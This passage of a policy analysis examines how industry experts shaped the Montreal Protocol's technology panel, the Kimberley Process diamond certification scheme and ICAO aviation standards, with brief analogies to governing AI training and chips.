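The protocol requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One of these, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), advises on how fast users can replace each chemical. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, by the policy scholar Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two earlier assessments that had surveyed or consulted industry. In 1979 researchers at the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to prove these estimates wrong.

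The organisers of the new panel recruited the industry's engineers as members. They excluded employees of CFC producers in 1989 and 1990 because negotiators distrusted those companies after years of obstruction. The first tightening of the treaty therefore relied on companies that used CFCs rather than those that made them. The producers joined once they supported a phase-out. Of everyone who had served by April 2007, 47% came from industry and 23% from government (TEAP 2007). Employers or sponsors pay for members' time, which came to more than 4,000 working days in a typical year.

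The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets out how appointments work now. A government must nominate each member of the main panel, which has about 20 seats, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. Below the panel are committees for particular sectors, with about 20 members each. Each committee's co-chairs appoint its members after consulting the candidates' governments. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or a government, and current representatives of a party may not serve.

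An assessment usually starts with a request from the parties. In 1990, for example, they asked how soon it would be technically feasible to stop using the solvent methyl chloroform, and what that would cost. The relevant committee breaks the sector down into specific uses and assesses whether each substitute works, how toxic and flammable it is, how much energy it needs, what it costs and when suppliers can deliver it. The members write their report by consensus and record any minority view. The main panel can attach comments but cannot alter the findings, and governments do not edit the text. The report goes to the parties, who then negotiate dates.

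| Panel's finding | Parties' decision |
|---|---|
| 1989: a cut of over 95% in the five controlled CFCs is feasible by 2000 | 1990, London: complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1989: a cut of at least 90% in methyl chloroform is feasible by 2000 | 1990, London: methyl chloroform added to the treaty |
| 1991: users could give up virtually all CFCs between 1995 and 1997 | 1992, Copenhagen: phase-out by 1996 |
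| 1995: ending HCFCs by 2015 is feasible but unjustifiably costly | 1995, Vienna: phase-out by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |

(HCFCs are CFC substitutes that still contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone.)

Parson attributes the panel's reliability mainly to its mix of members. Companies selling substitutes wanted a fast transition, companies that would have to pay for it wanted a slow one, and each side knew enough to challenge the other's claims, like the opposed experts in the biased-adviser model. Parson also thinks the companies needed a reason to take part. The 1987 treaty already required a 50% cut, and members got help in meeting it from engineers at other companies, with protection from antitrust law. When companies thought they could still block controls, they sent fewer serious experts and the reports were weaker. Members also held back what they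 knew when a finding could determine whether one company's product succeeded or failed.

The HCFC finding of 1995 is harder to judge. DuPont and the French producer Elf Atochem had invested heavily in HCFCs and wanted to keep selling them for a long time, and the panel's view on cost supported a later phase-out date. Environmental groups objected that the decision reflected the industry's needs. But refrigeration equipment lasts for decades, so an expert with no stake might have reached the same view. It's easier to check whether a substitute cleans a circuit board than whether a cost is justified, so the panel's advice deserves less trust on cost.

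### Replacing CFC-113

The electronics industry used the solvent CFC-113 to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. In early 1988 this looked like one of the hardest uses of CFCs to end. Chemical companies said CFC-113 would be much harder to replace than the most common CFCs, and electronics manufacturers called it essential. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents.

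Later in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived cleaner could replace CFCs for cleaning circuit boards. Other companies developed similar methods, or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. By 1991 some factories had cut their CFC use to 95% below the 1987 level, and nearly all the major electronics companies had promised to stop using CFCs by 1995. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. The 1990 revision had required a 50% cut in CFCs from 1986 levels by 1995.

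This was a real change in behaviour, and it came well before the rule. It is less clear how much of the change the industry seat caused. AT&T made its announcement in the year the first panels were being organised, so the panels had little or no influence on it. One electronics manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that the company could see a ban coming and preferred to move at its own pace. The solvent was also a tiny part of the finished product's cost, and electronics companies depended on the chemical industry for little else.

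The panel probably did more to spread the new methods than to invent them. Its members took what they learned back to their own industries. Stephen Andersen, who co-chaired the solvents committee, also chaired a US Defense Department committee that could approve alternatives, which must have helped with the military's requirement. The panel also found that users could eliminate 90% to 95% of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000. This weakened the case of methyl chloroform's makers, who were lobbying in London to keep the chemical out of the treaty.

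The refrigeration sector also had its own committee, yet its use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990 and fell only slowly afterwards. Its manufacturers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a similar gas. Its equipment was also harder to redesign. Sectors with the same kind of seat therefore changed at very different rates, and the companies' commercial ties probably mattered more than their committee seats.

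### Exemptions for inhalers and methyl bromide

After a chemical's phase-out date, a government can ask the other parties to let it keep making or importing the chemical for particular purposes. The main "essential use" of CFCs was as a propellant in asthma inhalers. "Critical uses" apply only to methyl bromide, a gas that farmers put into soil to kill pests before planting. Both exemptions require that no technically and economically feasible substitute is available. An essential use must also be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, while a critical use only has to be one whose loss would cause a "significant market disruption". Commercial loss can therefore justify a critical-use exemption, and anyone drafting exemptions for AI training runs would have to decide whether to allow the same.

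In both cases, users apply to their own government, which decides what to request. A committee assesses the request, and the parties decide. The inhaler committee had an obvious conflict of interest, because some of its experts worked for the drug companies that made CFC inhalers. In the panel's own history, the committee's co-chairs called these experts "remarkably independent", but they were judging close colleagues.

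According to the same history, up to April 2007 the panel had only once recommended more than a government requested, for Russian inhalers in 2005, and the parties had never granted less than the panel recommended. This rules out only the crudest favouritism, since governments have good reason to request generous amounts. But it suggests that where exemptions were too generous, the parties were at least as responsible as the panel.

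Methyl bromide put the system under more strain. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 1 January 2005, apart from agreed exemptions (TEAP, 2004). Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, reported approvals of 13,466 tonnes for developed countries for 2006, including 8,075 for the United States. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the American requests and authorisations as percentages of a baseline of about 25,500 tonnes. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* lists how much of the gas made before 2005 remained in stock.

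| Year | US request (tonnes, approx.) | Authorised (tonnes, approx.) | US stock at start of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,900 | 9,500 | 12,994 |
| 2006 | 8,900 | 8,100 | 9,974 |
| 2007 | 7,400 | 6,600 | 7,941 |
| 2008 | 5,900 | 5,400 | 6,458 |
| 2010 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,064 |
| 2012 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,249 |

In the first four years, the parties never authorised less methyl bromide than the panel recommended. At the start of each of those years, the United States had more in stock than the parties authorised for the entire year, yet the parties still allowed new production. In November 2004 they had already permitted the United States to produce and import 6,898 tonnes for 2006, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). Some reserve may have been prudent, but a stock of more than a year's supply is hard to reconcile with a critical need for more.

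The exemptions weakened the rule considerably. The rule required American consumption to fall to zero in 2005, but the parties authorised use equal to 37% of the baseline. The limit on production and imports in the previous two years had been 30%.

Whether this was capture depends on the period. Industry pressure weakened the ban for several years, but the definition of capture requires a lasting shift, and this one did not last. Growers asked for the exemptions, and the US government pressed for them. Jonathan Banks, who had co-chaired the methyl bromide committee, said that aggressive business interests had targeted the committee and that the parties restructured it in response. In 2005 the parties also asked the panel to report each year how much methyl bromide each country had requested, received and either licensed or used (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XVII/9*). By 2012 the American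 authorisation had fallen to 4% of the baseline, though the panel was still evaluating requests in 2024 (TEAP 2024).

### Disclosure of interest

The parties set disclosure rules for panel members and tightened them twice in six years. From 2006, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19* required members to declare each year any business, government or financial interest that might call their objectivity into question, and any company funding for their participation. An interest counted as a conflict only if it would influence the member's work, which is hard to establish.

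Under the present rules, which date from November 2012, a conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs a member's objectivity, or appears to, or creates an unfair advantage for someone. Members must disclose their patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, and those of their partners and dependants, and report any material change within 30 days. They may withhold commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussion of the related topics. If consultation fails to settle a case, three-quarters of the other panel members can exclude the member from a defined area of work.

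Neither working for an affected company nor holding strong opinions disqualifies anyone. The rules do not apply to past interests that no longer matter or to the mere possibility of a future job. The declarations are public and can be frank. On the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page, for example, the refrigeration consultant Ray Gluckman lists trade associations and individual companies among his clients and says he advises them on the possible effects of future regulation.

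Disclosure helps the parties decide whose claims to examine more closely. It does not reveal what an adviser leaves out, even when the adviser's bias is fully known, as in the biased-adviser model. Having rival experts in the room probably protects the parties better than disclosure forms do. The panel reported in 2007 that it had found its code of conduct harder to enforce on government employees and their paid consultants than on people from industry.

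### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

Two other features of the protocol could account for much of its success. The first is a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty in the controlled chemicals and some products that contain them. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of only 15 manufacturers at the start. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supply, or its customers if it made CFCs.

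The second is the Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to create in London in 1990. Developed countries pay into it to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching, and had contributed $5 billion by November 2023. Seven members from each group run the fund, and a decision needs a majority in both groups. India and China joined the protocol after the parties had agreed to create the fund.

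GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* credits the combination of trade measures, finance and technology transfer for the treaty's growth from 24 signatories to almost every country. That seems right, and a committee of engineers could not have achieved it. But trade measures and the fund don't explain why American and European electronics companies moved faster than the treaty required, because their governments had already joined and the fund didn't pay them. National laws and taxes, customers and the prospect of stricter rules explain that better, along with the panel's help in finding substitutes.

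The causes also overlap, because panel members worked as consultants for the agencies that spent the fund's money. They designed projects in developing countries and brought practical experience back to the committees. An agreement that copied only the panel would therefore lose some of the experience that made the panel useful, as well as the penalty for staying outside the agreement.

### The unreported CFC-11

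The parties check compliance mainly through annual figures from governments, which get them largely from companies. This worked well early on. Before the treaty, DuPont had helped the chemical manufacturers' association build a reliable system for reporting CFC production, and in 1986 DuPont's scientists used the figures to see that growth in other uses had cancelled out the effect of the aerosol ban.

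By 2010 every party was supposed to have ended production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. The gas still leaks from old foam and equipment, but its concentration in the air should have fallen at a predictable rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. They were less sure of the size of the increase, because changes in how air circulates through the stratosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise.

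In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the increase to eastern China. Using measurements from stations downwind in South Korea and Japan, they estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and they thought new production was the likely cause. The Stimson Center recounts that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, also traced illegal production and use to China.

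China took some early measures against the violations. In 2021 two groups of scientists, one of them again led by Montzka, reported that emissions had dropped sharply. Global emissions in 2019 were about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise.

The production did not show up in company reporting because the companies responsible chose not to report it. Industry's seats on the committees also helped little, since engineers from law-abiding companies may not know about an illegal foam factory. Scientists detected the breach because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and they had measured it for decades. They could locate the source of part of the emissions only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind, and many other regions had none nearby. Even so, they discovered the rise in emissions several years after it began.

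### The phase-out and the Kigali Amendment

Developed countries have stopped nearly all production of CFCs for uses that release them, and developing countries have followed. Developed countries ended most use of HCFCs in 2020, and developing countries are due to do so by 2030, though both are allowed some for servicing equipment. The phase-out still does not cover methyl bromide used to fumigate traded goods against pests. Scientists who reviewed the treaty in 2022 expected the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century.

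Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not destroy ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The parties responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which reduces HFCs without eliminating them. Developed countries that ratify it must cut production and consumption by 85% from their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut by 80% by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India, has until 2028 to freeze and 2047 to cut by 85%.

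DuPont supported a phase-out of HFCs, as it had supported limits on CFCs, and both times it had newer refrigerants to sell. Its refrigerant business became a separate company, Chemours, in 2015 and invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reported, based on documents the EPA released, that Chemours executives met the agency's head in May 2017 to discuss these coolants. According to the report, Chemours wanted help promoting them and holding off more environmentally friendly rivals. The panel's disclosure rules did not apply to that meeting.

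## Firms as keepers of trade records: the Kimberley Process for diamonds

The Kimberley Process depends on records, many of them written by traders, because diamonds themselves are hard to trace. They are small, valuable and easy to hide, and once dealers have mixed stones from several mines, it is very hard to tell where each one came from. Governments in the ozone regime could compare company reports with measurements of the air, but the Kimberley Process has no such check on its paperwork.

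### Why the trade wanted a scheme

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Most of the stones came from river gravel (alluvial deposits), where individual diggers can reach them with simple tools. The UN Security Council banned uncertified diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000 (Binzel, Fehr and Link, *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, 2024). Rebels evaded both bans by smuggling stones into neighbouring countries that did not require proof of origin.

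Two campaign groups, Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, published reports on this trade, and the industry began to fear a consumer boycott. Fafo, a Norwegian research foundation, judged in 2002 that the diamond business had never faced such a challenge to its legitimacy. De Beers had the most to lose, because it sold well over half of the world's rough diamonds at the time and had spent decades advertising diamonds as a symbol of love. In late 1999 it stopped buying almost all Angolan stones.

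A certification scheme also suited De Beers commercially. It got most of its diamonds from large mines in Botswana, South Africa and Namibia, far from any rebel army, so it could prove their origin cheaply, which dealers who bought loose alluvial stones could not do. This advantage fits Stigler's argument that firms seek regulation that benefits them, although fear of a boycott is enough to explain what De Beers did.

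The governments of those same three countries called the first meeting, in the South African town of Kimberley, in May 2000. That July the diamond trade founded the World Diamond Council (WDC) to represent it. The WDC's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process* traces the scheme's operating system to a working paper by WDC experts. Governments adopted the scheme in November 2002, and it formally began in January 2003, less than three years after the first meeting. The industry's working paper probably saved time.

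The scheme relies on national laws rather than a treaty, with each government passing its own laws to meet common minimum standards. Members may trade rough diamonds only with other members, which made staying out expensive, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did. Fourteen African countries took part from the start, including all the major exporters.

### Who decides

Only governments and the European Union are full members, which the scheme calls participants. By December 2026 there were 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The founding text, *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2002), requires participants to decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Industry and civil society attend as observers and have no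 vote.

The observers do much of the work between the yearly plenary meetings. The World Diamond Council (WDC) sits on all six standing working groups and committees, and says in a presentation that its purpose there includes protecting "the interest of our industry" (World Diamond Council, 2024). It chairs the group of diamond experts, which deals with customs codes and methods of valuing stones. In 2019 the chair was a WDC board member from Alrosa, the Russian mining company. WDC members also ran the scheme's administrative support from 2013 until governments set up a permanent secretariat.

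Campaign groups have an observer, the Civil Society Coalition. It sits with the World Diamond Council on the working group that monitors compliance, and both can join the teams that visit a country to review its controls. But a visit needs that country's consent, and the team's report is posted on a restricted part of the scheme's website. The founding text also asks everyone involved to keep compliance matters strictly confidential. An observer that sees evidence of a breach may therefore have trouble using it.

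### From the mine to the import office

The Kimberley Process is least demanding at the start of the supply chain, where, for example, a digger in Sierra Leone sells stones from a river bed to a local dealer, who sells them to an exporter. Its founding text recommends, but does not require, that governments license miners and dealers and make dealers keep sales records for five years. Governments are bound only to have a system of internal controls "designed to eliminate" conflict diamonds from shipments.

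The exporter takes the parcel to a government office, where officials may ask for a declaration that the stones are not conflict diamonds. They then seal the parcel in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate that is hard to forge. The text recommends that officials also email the weight, value and origin to the importing country, so that nobody can swap the contents on the way.

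If the parcel goes to Antwerp, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002) governs the next checks. An EU office checks that the certificate is valid and the seals are unbroken. It can open every container or select some based on risk. If everything matches, it confirms the certificate within ten working days. Otherwise it detains the shipment, but it may release it if the fault was unintentional and has been corrected.

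Antwerp's dealers then sort the stones by size and quality, often combining parcels from several countries into what the regulation calls a parcel of mixed origin. When a dealer exports it, the EU office needs conclusive evidence that the stones entered the EU lawfully. If the dealer belongs to a trade organisation on an approved list, the office may accept the dealer's own signed declaration as that evidence.

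In exchange, the EU requires a listed organisation to make its members guarantee on every invoice that their rough diamonds are conflict-free, keep their invoices for three years and hire an independent auditor to check them. The organisation must also expel serious offenders and publish their names. Officials can demand access to the records, and the European Commission can take the organisation off the list, in which case its members' paperwork would lose its legal force.

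*The Key to Kimberley*, an early set of country case studies by IMPACT (then called Partnership Africa Canada), identified the scheme's main weakness. Governments had put most of their effort into securing transfers between countries, with sealed containers and forgery-resistant certificates. But a certificate is also a statement about what happened before the parcel reached the export office, and a secure seal does not make that statement true.

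| Stage | Who makes the record | How a false origin can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mine to exporter | Miners and dealers | Someone smuggles stones across a border and sells them as local |
| First export | The exporter, then officials | Officials accept a false declaration, by mistake or for a bribe |
| Sorting and re-export | Dealers, then officials | Mixing separates the stones from the record of their country |
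| Cutting, polishing and sale | Each seller, on the invoice | Honest sellers repeat a dishonest supplier's guarantee |

### The industry's guarantee for polished stones

Government certification ends when a rough diamond is cut and polished. India cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). After cutting, a buyer has only the industry's System of Warranties, which the WDC introduced in 2002. A company that uses it prints a declaration on each invoice to assure the next buyer that the diamonds are conflict-free.

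The EU regulation prescribes an invoice guarantee for rough diamonds, which sellers may base on personal knowledge or on their supplier's written guarantee. Most sellers far from the mine have only the supplier's guarantee. If the first seller lied, every later seller can repeat the false statement in good faith, and later buyers gain no further evidence. Some proposals would require a chain of custody for AI chips, meaning an unbroken record of who held each chip. Such a record has to follow the item itself, whereas the diamond warranties follow invoices, which can go with any stone of about the right weight and quality.

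IDEX Online's *New World Diamond Council Warranty Rules Take Effect* reports that the transition to the WDC's revised warranty system, launched five years earlier, ended on 21 September 2026. Previously, a company only had to print a warranty statement. Now it has to register on a WDC website and complete a self-assessment every year, after which it receives an identification number it can put on its invoices. It must also commit to standards on human rights, labour, corruption and money laundering. Companies have to keep copies of the declarations they make and receive, as Liedtke (2021) reported at the launch in *Diamond industry 'ready to reform' with launch of upgraded industry-applied mechanism*.

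The revision calls for companies to promise much more than before, and registration should make it easier to trace each promise to the company that made it. But the system is voluntary, and companies assess themselves through an online questionnaire. A dealer willing to sign a false invoice would presumably give false answers there too. The questionnaire is therefore a weaker test than the independent audits of individual companies that the scheme's founding text envisaged.

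### Whether the scheme reduced conflict

Estimates of conflict diamonds' share of the world diamond trade in the late 1990s ranged from about 4%, the industry's figure, to about 15%, the figure campaigners preferred. The industry has since put the share below 1%. None of these figures rests on a count, because smuggling isn't publicly recorded. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone also ended in 2002, before the scheme formally began, and that alone would have cut the share sharply.

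The figures depend on the definition too. A conflict diamond is essentially a rough diamond that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. The EU's diplomatic service wants to include diamonds that fund wars waged by states, and puts Russia's output at about a third of world production (EEAS, *Kimberley Process*, 2025). That change in wording alone could raise conflict diamonds' share from below 1% to about a third.

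The case of the Republic of Congo is better evidence that the scheme's records could expose a false origin. The country was exporting far more diamonds than its mines could plausibly produce, which suggested that dealers were passing off smuggled stones as Congolese. A review mission in 2004 found that the government could not account for the origin of the exports. The scheme removed the country from its list that July, closing the legal market to its rough diamonds, and readmitted it in 2007. The problem was visible in the records because the discrepancy was enormous. Smaller-scale smuggling into a country with substantial mines would be much harder to detect from the totals.

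Binzel and colleagues have produced the most careful estimate of the scheme's effect on war. They divided Africa into squares of about 55 kilometres a side and kept 10,128 of them, including 689 where the geology and river courses made alluvial diamonds likely. They used geology rather than actual mining because fighting affects where people mine. They then compared those 689 squares with the rest from 1997 to 2013, counting a square as having armed conflict in any year when at least one battle took place there.

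Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6% of the others. From 2002 to 2005, the figure for diamond squares fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest, more than half of its original level. The effect was slightly larger in the next two four-year periods. The researchers treated 2002 as the first year because governments had agreed that March to start issuing certificates at once.

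The end of the diamond wars in Angola and Sierra Leone does not seem to explain the whole result. Excluding those two countries cut the estimate for 2002–2005 by about half and left it statistically weak, but the later estimates, of 4.0 and 4.5 points, were much firmer. The effect also remained when the researchers accounted for each country's own year-to-year changes. They found no similar decline in places suited to alluvial gold, which the scheme doesn't cover.

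These are good tests, and they make some effect likely, but they don't fully separate the scheme's effect from that of the peace deals of the same years. Wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, which both have alluvial diamonds, formally ended in 2003. Adjusting for each country's yearly changes removes only what affected the whole country equally. A peace deal reduces fighting most where people had been fighting, and in these wars that was often near the diamonds. Earlier research is split. Binzel and colleagues cite one unpublished study that found less conflict and one that found no substantial effect, though they point out that the second focused on industrial mining.

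The study also measures the whole scheme, so it can't show what traders' records contributed. Citing research on Sierra Leone, it suggests that strict enforcement may matter less than whether governments can keep rebels' diamonds out of the formal market by any means. Official exports from producing countries rose significantly after the scheme began. If governments gained revenue and authority from that, state control of the export office may have done more for peace than traders' records did.

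Members of the Civil Society Coalition doubt that the Kimberley Process did much for peace. IPIS, a Belgian research group that belongs to the coalition, reports that a Zimbabwean colleague, Mukasiri Sibanda, asked when the scheme had ever stopped a conflict from emerging. Events in the Central African Republic give this doubt some support. Rebels seized power there in 2013, the situation described in the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, and the scheme banned the country's exports. It allowed some exports again in 2015, from approved zones, and readmitted the country fully in November 2024 (Kimberley Process 2024). In its closing statement to the next plenary, the coalition argued that embargoes like this one feed smuggling and violence unless strong measures support them (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process*, 2025).

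### Marange and the loss of Global Witness

The scheme's hardest case involved a government. In 2006 thousands of people rushed to dig for diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe. In late 2008 soldiers took over the fields and, according to human rights groups, killed about 200 miners. Because the army was not a rebel movement, the stones did not meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, despite the killings.

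Participants did respond, and in 2009 Zimbabwe agreed to a plan that restricted Marange exports until its controls improved. The scheme permitted some supervised sales in 2010. The WDC now cites the scheme's willingness to deal with violence outside its definition of conflict diamonds as a strength. In June 2011 participants met in Kinshasa and considered a plan to allow exports from two Marange operators. The United States, Canada and Israel rejected it, according to the trade blog Jewelry Duos. The scheme's chair announced that exports could go ahead anyway, and civil society representatives walked out. That November participants agreed by consensus to let the exports resume.

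Global Witness left in December 2011, saying that the scheme had failed to break the links between diamonds, violence and tyranny. This was a serious loss, because Global Witness had helped to start the campaign and, like Partnership Africa Canada, had documented the original trade. The Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* page lists both groups, with the WDC, among the founding members of the monitoring group in 2003. Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, left in 2017 and published *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) on the scheme's declining credibility.

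Marange is weak evidence of industry capture. The operators had a clear interest in exporting, but the Zimbabwean state owned one of the two operators in the Kinshasa plan and half of the other. Governments also made the decisions that mattered, and some held out for stricter terms. The need for consensus delayed the exports in June but no longer blocked them in November, once the objectors had accepted a deal.

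Monitoring has since weakened in less dramatic ways. The coalition complained in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. A year later IANS reported that the monitoring group had finalised six review reports and that participants had submitted 54 annual reports, which leaves at least a few of the 60 participants without one.

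### The definition of a conflict diamond

Participants have tried repeatedly to widen the definition. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that they failed in 2019, after a three-year review, and again in 2022, although the WDC's president had told them that failure was "not an option". They probably came closest in 2025.

That year the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of governments, proposed a new definition of conflict diamonds that added militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and other non-state groups to the rebels already covered, and mentioned the welfare of mining communities. It did not cover violence by governments. The WDC supported the proposal, and one of its staff chaired the subgroup that negotiated the text. At the plenary in Dubai that November, 30 countries backed it and six participants refused: Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United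 Kingdom. Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025) reported the list, which came from the African producers.

The six wanted the definition to include "state actors". JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) describes the positions. African governments said the phrase would infringe their sovereignty. Many people involved believed the EU's real target was Russia. Hans Merket of IPIS thought the attempt was hopeless from the start, because the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The WDC's president at the time, Feriel Zerouki, objected that treaties refer to non-state armed groups and never to state actors.

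The 2026 plenary, held in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December, also ended without agreement on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Zerouki's successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, used the opening session to ask for a decision at the meeting. In his closing speech he confirmed that the question was still open and said the WDC would ask Ghana, the chair for 2027, to take it up, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. He did not name the participants that had prevented agreement. The plenary did adopt four decisions, on the secretariat's funding and budget and on who would lead the scheme.

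### Capture by industry, by states or by neither

The diamond industry could plausibly have captured the scheme at the start, since the WDC drafted it and it stopped at the cutting workshop, leaving polished stones to companies' own declarations. But there is no good evidence that governments wanted to certify polished stones and that companies talked them out of it, and certifying them would have been far more work for customs offices. The scheme also doesn't show the shift in policy that Carpenter and Moss's test requires, because its stated purpose has been to stop rebels from selling rough diamonds since 2003.

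The charge fits even less well on the definition, where the industry asked for a broader rule and states refused. There is no sign that the WDC requested the reform to gain some credit while expecting others to veto it, and the coalition thanked the WDC's subgroup chair for her work. The WDC's motive was still commercial. One of its earlier presidents, quoted in World Diamond Council's *As Kimberley Process considers options for strengthening KPCS*, warned that everyone would suffer if consumers turned away. The version it backed also placed little burden on mining companies, because it left out the governments that license their mines.

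The coalition mostly blames governments. After the 2019 plenary, its coordinator said that the scheme, despite its three-sided structure on paper, was "a government-dominated body that fails to transcend national interests" (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, *Press release on behalf of the Civil Society Coalition*). In 2025 the coalition refused to single out the six Western participants and said that vetoes had come "from all sides". It opposed wording that would treat violence as a problem only when non-state groups committed it. It also pointed out that a better definition alone would achieve little, because any decision to classify particular stones as conflict diamonds could also be vetoed.

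This seems the most accurate account, but several governments are in the diamond business themselves. Botswana and De Beers each own half of the country's main mining company, and Russian public bodies hold most of Alrosa. When such a government vetoes a stricter rule, it may be protecting its sovereignty, its revenue or its company, and an outsider can't tell which. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture by industry is hard to apply here because it assumes that the regulator and the regulated are separate.

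Companies' influence may be easier to see in smaller matters. The chair of the 2025 plenary used his closing speech to air a complaint from a mining company, Letšeng Diamonds, about the accuracy of a film the coalition had shown (Bin Sulayem 2025, *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*). The complaint may have been justified. The coalition told the same meeting that some participants were trying to limit its input and its role in oversight. Losing that role would matter more than another failed vote on the definition, because the others who check the records are governments and traders, and both earn money from the stones.

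IMPACT has given up on reforming the scheme. In November 2025, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*, it called the Kimberley Process a poor model for governing minerals and noted that other sectors now make companies, rather than governments, responsible for investigating supply chains. Putting this duty on companies would avoid the veto, because one large importing country could impose it on its own. But companies would still write the records, so that country would need inspectors with the power to examine them and a penalty for falsifying them.

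## Firms as authors of standards: airlines and aircraft makers at ICAO

Airlines and aircraft makers continually help write new rules at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whereas the diamond industry drafted the Kimberley Process once and has struggled to amend it since. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. The standards bind states in principle, while the recommended practices are advisory.

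### From expert panel to national law

The Chicago Convention of 1944 established ICAO. Its 193 member states meet every three years in an Assembly, which elects a Council of 36 states to govern between meetings. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how ICAO makes rules in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection the company commissioned for ideas on governing AI.

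A safety standard usually begins as a proposal to the Council, which refers it to the Air Navigation Commission. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, states nominate the 19 commissioners, who act independently, and people from industry attend as observers. One of the commission's technical panels studies the problem and drafts the text. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says these panels are generally made up of state and industry experts. The commission then sends the draft to states and industry for comment and revises it.

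Adopting a standard requires two-thirds of the Council, or 24 votes. States then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect about four months after adoption unless a majority of them disapprove. The whole process typically takes about two years.

Companies have no vote at any stage, but their engineers help to draft the text, and a Council of diplomats is unlikely to rewrite the specification for a collision-warning system. This has worked well for safety, because a crash frightens customers away from every airline and so the industry's interest mostly coincides with the public's.

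An ICAO standard applies to an airline only when the airline's government writes it into national law. A government that intends to deviate from the standard can file a "difference" with ICAO. Filing carries no legal penalty, but other states may cite the difference as a reason to refuse the country's aircraft.

The two most important trade bodies here are the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents about 350 airlines, and the International Coordinating Council of Aerospace Industries Associations (ICCAIA), which represents manufacturers. Both are observers on ICAO's environmental committee. IATA also submits papers to the Assembly, and *High Expectations for 42nd ICAO Assembly* (African Pilot, 2025) reports that ICAO accepted 14 of them for the 2025 session.

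### Audits of governments

ICAO audits governments and leaves them to inspect airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate safety laws and enough oversight to make those laws work. By January 2025 they had audited 187 states, which oversee 99% of international traffic, according to ICAO. Anyone can look up a country's scores. States can delay an audit, though, and ICAO postponed ten audit activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024.

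ICAO cannot punish a state that fails to meet its standards, but countries with large markets can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments, and in May 2021 it found that Mexico fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and US airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight codes. The FAA lifted these limits in September 2023, after giving Mexico technical help. The European Union instead bans individual airlines. IATA also requires its member airlines to pass an audit.

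### The fare conferences

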